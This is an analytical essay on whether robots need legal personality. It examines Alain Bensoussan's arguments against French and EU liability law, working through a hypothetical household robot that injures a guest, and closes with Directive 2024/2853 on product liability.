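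Rivers are his other example. New Zealand has made the Whanganui River a legal person, as *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) mentions, and in March 2017 an Indian high court gave fundamental rights to a river, though India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July. Bensoussan said in 2020 that robots could hardly have fewer rights than certain rivers. But rivers received rights because people pollute them and legal personality allows someone to go to court on their behalf, not because rivers are sophisticated. In most of what Bensoussan has written, the robot causes the damage rather than suffering it, so the precedent shows how to protect a robot but does not help a pedestrian the robot runs over.

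### A new species

Some of Bensoussan's other statements are hard to reconcile with his denials. In the 2020 interview he said that robots would receive rights and obligations that would assimilate them "peu ou prou" (more or less) to natural persons. But in 2013 he had used almost the same words about companies, whose rights "assimilate" them to natural persons in that they can own property, open a bank account and sue. He was probably reusing the phrase, and if so he meant that robots would have legal powers similar to those of natural persons, not similar worth.

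No such explanation works for Bensoussan's 2018 column in Planète Robots, *Le droit naturel base de la personne robot ?* It builds on a blog post of 10 July 2018, the same month he denied that robots would be the equals of man. The column grounds the robot person in natural law, which he defines as the law that derives from the very nature of a being and which it is immoral to violate. He calls robots a "nouvelle espèce" (new species) and says this implies recognising their right to sovereignty. He writes that a robot's freedom lies in being able to decide "en ses algorithmes et conscience", a play on the French expression for deciding in all conscience. He also describes each robot as unique, and derives its identification number, IP address and assets from that uniqueness.

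This undermines his best argument. In 2013 he described corporate personality as a pure legal construction that answers practical needs. Such a construction can be useful without describing anything's nature, and a legislature can withdraw it when it stops being useful. If robots are persons by nature, the legislature is only recognising that fact, and it would be wrong to refuse. He cannot defend the robot person as both a harmless fiction and a natural right. Loiseau suspects that supporters want to raise robots to a form of humanity. That seemed unfair to Bensoussan's cautious position in 2013, but it is reasonable when applied to this column.

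The precedents in the column don't support legal personality for robots either. Bensoussan cites neutrality and humanitarian intervention in international law, and arbitration, as examples of legal rules that no state imposed. They might show that countries could develop common rules about robots without waiting for their parliaments, but none of them created a new kind of rights-holder. Even Slama, who assumes that androids will one day be sovereign and would then consider giving them fundamental rights, put a bracketed question mark after Bensoussan's appeal to natural law.

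Bensoussan has also moved away from the idea of sovereignty. By 2020 he wanted each robot to have a *raison d'être*, a statement of purpose like those French companies have been able to adopt since 2019. The designer or the user would write it into the robot's source code. It might stop the robot from working without human interaction, or stop a self-learning algorithm from making individual decisions unless a human can intervene. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the robot is not sovereign, because other people write its purpose and can override its decisions.

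Bensoussan's references to dignity give less support than they seem to for the objection that he treats machines as human. In a 2020 interview, he explained that "dignity by design" largely means that robots should respect people's dignity, freedom and privacy. But he also said that as AI comes closer to human intelligence, we will have to protect robots from mistreatment.

There is some evidence that people want this. Slama describes a workshop in which Kate Darling, a robot ethicist, asked participants to mistreat Pleo, a small robotic dinosaur, and they felt uneasy or refused. But as Corval explains, Darling would protect robots by restricting what people may do to them, without making the robots persons. Her reason is that cruelty to lifelike machines may teach people to be cruel to living things. A parliament could pass such a law whether or not it believed robots were a new species,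 and robots would still legally be things.

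## Does the law need a robot person to compensate victims?

Bensoussan's practical argument for the robot person is that it would fill a gap in liability he sees when nobody can tell which human is responsible for a robot. Audit (2024), in *Faut-il conférer la personnalité juridique aux (robots) androïdes ?*, tested this argument in detail against French law. Audit, who teaches law at Paris-Panthéon-Assas, finished the study in December 2020, so it describes product liability before the EU reformed it.

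One of Bensoussan's examples is a robot that looks after an elderly person. It senses that the person is dangerously dehydrated, finds no water in the taps or fridge, and decides to go out and buy some, although nobody programmed it to deal with a water cut. Suppose the same robot learns, months after the sale, that its owner sleeps better if it switches off the hall light before fetching water at night. A friend staying over walks into the robot in the dark, falls and breaks her hip. Who should have to compensate her?

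### Claiming against the manufacturer

The friend could start with product liability. She would have to show that the robot lacked the safety people can legitimately expect. She can sue the company that built the robot over a defect in any part of it, including the software, so it matters less to her whether a separate software firm would also be liable. The law was less clear on that point. The European Commission said in 1988 that the rules covered software, described products as tangible goods in 1999, and still called the question open in 2020.

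The manufacturer would reply that the defect did not exist when it put the robot on the market. The old rules allow this defence, and it seems to succeed here. The friend could argue that the robot was defective from the first day because it could learn dangerous habits. Audit finds this arguable but rejects it, because it would make every learning robot defective. In his view, people can't expect a robot that writes some of its own rules to be as safe as one that only follows a program. This is more a policy choice than a reading of the law. Someone who buys a robot for a frail parent may well expect it to be safer than other machines.

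Even if nobody could predict what the robot would learn, he still holds the manufacturer liable if the victim shows that it could have foreseen the danger of the particular act and blocked that act. His clearest case is a movement that directly injures someone. If the robot had learned to push people out of its way, the friend would win. Switching off a light hurts nobody directly, so her case is harder, but a designer could have foreseen the danger of a heavy machine moving through a dark hallway. Audit adds in a footnote that designers could forbid certain results instead of listing forbidden behaviours. The more results the courts expect designers to forbid, the less the defence protects manufacturers.

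Manufacturers have another defence if scientific knowledge at the time of marketing did not allow anyone to detect the defect. Audit thinks this defence fails because everyone already knows that a learning robot may learn something harmful. Poullet (2021), in *Le robot face à son juge*, a study of Belgian law, disagrees and expects learning to make both defences easier to use. Audit is right about the general risk, but a court could still ask whether anyone could have detected this particular flaw, so the friend might lose.

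### Claiming against the owner

Keeper's liability requires a defect in Belgium but not in France, as Poullet explains, so the friend who broke her hip would have an easier claim under French law. French courts presume that the owner is the keeper, unless the owner proves that someone else had taken over the use, direction and control of the thing. The friend can therefore claim against the person she was visiting.

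That is awkward between friends, but an insurer may pay. At a French parliamentary hearing in December 2015, Stéphane Pénet, of the French insurers' federation, said that if a child causes damage with a drone, the parents are liable and their liability insurance pays (Le Déaut and Sido, 2016, *Les robots et la loi*). The same kind of policy could cover a household robot, unless the insurer excludes it.

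The owner's best argument is that they were not in control, because they were asleep and had not asked for water. Audit thinks the courts could treat an order as use, direction and control, though he admits that this is partly a fiction, because the algorithm decides how to carry out the order. This is harder to argue when the robot acts on its own initiative. Audit quotes Loiseau's answer that users can still have control when they do not master the robot's decisions, if control broadly means the ability to stop the machine. According to Rouvière, Loiseau concludes that product liability and keeper's liability would already cover the damage robots cause.

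A sleeping owner can't switch anything off, so Loiseau's answer doesn't explain how they could have prevented the accident. It works better as a rule about who pays. French law already makes people pay for things they can't control at the time. For example, a dog's owner is liable even if the dog has escaped. Audit reports that Nevejans suggested reasoning about robots in the same way. Audit finds the comparison apt but unnecessary, because keeper's liability leads to the same result.

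The owner might try to pass the claim to the software's designer. In 1956, in a case about a bottle of liquid oxygen, France's highest civil court distinguished between control of a thing's internal structure and control of how someone uses it. Audit doubts that this distinction works for a robot, whose internal program also determines how it moves. EU law is also an obstacle, because member states can't run a second liability regime for defective products alongside the European one.

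Audit fears that this last rule could defeat the friend's claim against the owner too. He first says that the victim will always be able to sue the owner, but later predicts that the courts will probably reject any claim about a product's safety once they find no defect. If they do, Loiseau is wrong and the law has a gap. But Audit's prediction looks too pessimistic. In the *Dutrueux* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice let France keep a no-fault rule for a hospital whose heated mattress had burned a patient, because the European rules were about producers and the hospital had not made the mattress. An owner who did not make the robot is in a similar position.

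### What a robot person would add

If the robot were a legal person, the friend would claim against it. Audit accepts that this would settle who is responsible, but objects that the friend would still have to negotiate with the robot's human representative and could recover only what the robot owns. Poullet makes a similar criticism, naming Bensoussan. He thinks the proposal favours the companies that sell robots and only moves the problem, because it is unclear what assets the robot could use to pay.

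Supporters can answer that other people, or an insurer, would pay whatever the robot's own funds don't cover. Audit calls this incoherent. He argues that the robot was made liable because its autonomy made it wrong to hold humans liable, so if humans have to pay anyway, its autonomy was not a reason to exempt them. He also expects whoever provides the robot's capital to want protection from further claims in return, as shareholders do. He is therefore surprised to find a cascade of liable people in *Droit des robots*, the book Bensoussan wrote with his son Jérémy.

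"Incoherent" is too strong, because making one person liable need not release the others, as Audit accepts in a footnote about contracts. He does show that a robot person is redundant if enough other people are also liable. That is still a serious problem for Bensoussan, who needs to show that the new status would help the friend.

If the robot is insured, someone must pay the premiums. A robot with €10,000 of capital that pays €1,000 a year will have neither money nor insurance after ten years. A robot taxi might earn its premiums, but this robot earns nothing. If the owner pays instead, Audit thinks it would be simpler to make the owner liable and require them to insure themselves. The robot's capital would be available immediately, but he points out that insurance provides almost the same security. He also doesn't accept the argument in the Bensoussans' book that personality would make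 the law more predictable, because a rule that every owner is liable for their robot would be just as predictable.

### Owners, insurers and a fund

Audit would make the owner liable, without fault, for harmful behaviour that the robot learned and the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen. He chooses the owner because users may be hard to identify or unable to pay. Owners would remain liable even if they proved that they had handed the robot over to someone else, for example by renting it out. A register would show who owns each autonomous robot, and owners would have to take out insurance. A compensation fund, financed mainly by manufacturers, would pay victims who still received too little.

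His reasons for sparing manufacturers are less convincing. He says that making them pay would burden them with an unavoidable consequence of how learning robots work, and that concern for their reputation would deter carelessness almost as well as damages. But the public may never hear that a robot broke someone's hip at home. Manufacturers' payments into the fund would encourage safety only if the makers of more dangerous robots had to pay more.

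In her 2016 study, Nevejans also preferred insurance, perhaps with a fund, but she divided liability among more people:

- If the buyer of an open-source robot installs an application that causes damage, whoever programmed the application is liable.
- The designer or producer is liable for mistakes in design or production, such as an error in an algorithm.
- The user or owner is liable for damage the robot does in use or while it is still learning.
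- If several customers have rented a robot and nobody can tell which of them taught it the harmful behaviour, the company that rents it out is liable.

This is fairer to the people who might have to pay, but worse for the friend, who must find out why the robot switched off the light before she knows whom to sue. Nevejans also wrote that only a "physical person" should be liable. She can't have meant this literally, since most robot producers are companies.

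Nevejans does identify a problem with schemes like Audit's. If special rules apply only to autonomous robots, the parties may first have to pay an expert to establish whether the robot is autonomous. She suggested applying the same rules to all robots, which Audit could do without giving up anything important.

She objected to making the robot the liable party, but she did not think existing law was enough. At the 2015 hearing she said the law had real gaps only in places, such as self-driving cars. But by October 2016 she was praising Parliament's draft for seeking liability rules designed for autonomous robots.

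Pénet was more satisfied with the existing law, at least for cars. Under France's traffic accident law, the insurer of a vehicle involved in an accident pays the victim first and then looks for anyone else who may be liable. In the hearing record published by Le Déaut and Sido, he says that this law is perfectly compatible with self-driving cars, and dismisses a separate liability law for robots as illusory and utopian. He represented the industry that sells the insurance, but he described the motor rules accurately, and they compensate pedestrians without making the car a person.

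### Bensoussan's replies in 2021

Bensoussan argued against manufacturer liability to Rozenfeld in June 2021 on the grounds that identical cars learn differently. But at the 2015 hearing, the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron had said that robots of the same model send what they learn to a shared server and update themselves from it, so all of them would make the same mistake in the same situation.

Even if each car did learn separately, Bensoussan's own comparison weakens his argument. He compared the manufacturer's liability, which he thought too arbitrary to last, to parents' liability for their children. French law has held parents liable for their children since 1804, even though siblings also turn out differently.

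Bensoussan also claimed that the French ordinance of April 2021 on self-driving cars had implicitly recognised the robot person. He argued that whatever takes over from the driver must be autonomous and should therefore be responsible, unless the law uses a fiction to make someone else liable. By his own account, the ordinance does this by moving responsibility to the manufacturer. It gives the car no duties, property or right to go to court, so it is hard to see what part of legal personality France recognised.

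The word "delegate" doesn't help Bensoussan much either. A company delegates selling drinks to a vending machine, and Audit observes that nobody has felt the need to make the machine a person so that it can be the company's agent. If the reform concerns criminal liability, as Bensoussan later wrote, an injured pedestrian still relies on the ordinary rules on motor accidents for compensation.

Sophie Touhadian-Giely, a legal director at the car parts maker Valeo, told the 2015 hearing that it made no sense to let drivers hand over all the driving and still hold them fully responsible. She thought responsibility should logically pass to the system. But making the manufacturer liable would relieve the driver just as well as making the car liable.

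Bensoussan's best reply was no-fault insurance for the robot, which would help the friend more than anything else he has proposed. When Rozenfeld compared it to motor insurance, Bensoussan called the comparison a very good one, especially for pedestrians. But cars are insured without being legal persons, so the comparison is a good argument for compulsory insurance and doesn't show that robots need legal personality.

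### What the EU did

In June 2021 Bensoussan forecast that robots would have legal personality within ten years, but the EU was already moving away from the idea. In November 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission to study liability and new technologies had concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons could and should answer for the harm. In October 2020 Parliament agreed that AI systems did not need it and dropped the idea of the electronic person. It asked instead for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems.

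The AI liability directive, one of two directives the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal is a loss for victims, but it is not a sign that the law will recognise robots as persons, because under this directive too, victims would have claimed against a human or a company.

The other proposal became the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the product liability rules of 1985. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive treats software as a product, which settles the old doubt about software firms, but it does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.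 It therefore does not apply to someone who publishes a robot application as a hobby, although Nevejans would have made that person liable.

It also covers products that learn after they are sold. The Commission's draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, required courts to consider "any ability to continue to learn after deployment" when deciding whether a product is defective. The final text keeps this and adds the ability to acquire new features. Under one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, manufacturers who design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers also can't argue that a defect arose after the sale if it comes from software still under their control. Audit had recommended almost the opposite, that the EU declare that learned behaviour is not a defect if the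 manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen and blocked it.

The friend would have a much better claim against the manufacturer under the new rules, whether or not the robot had learned differently from others of its model. She would still have to prove a defect, though the directive makes this easier in technically complex cases. If the robot reached the market before the changeover, the old rules apply, even if the accident happens years later. She may then need to seek compensation from the owner, and the new directive does not require owners of household robots to have insurance. Bensoussan and Audit both identified that gap, and a legislature could close it by making insurance compulsory for robots, as it already is for cars.
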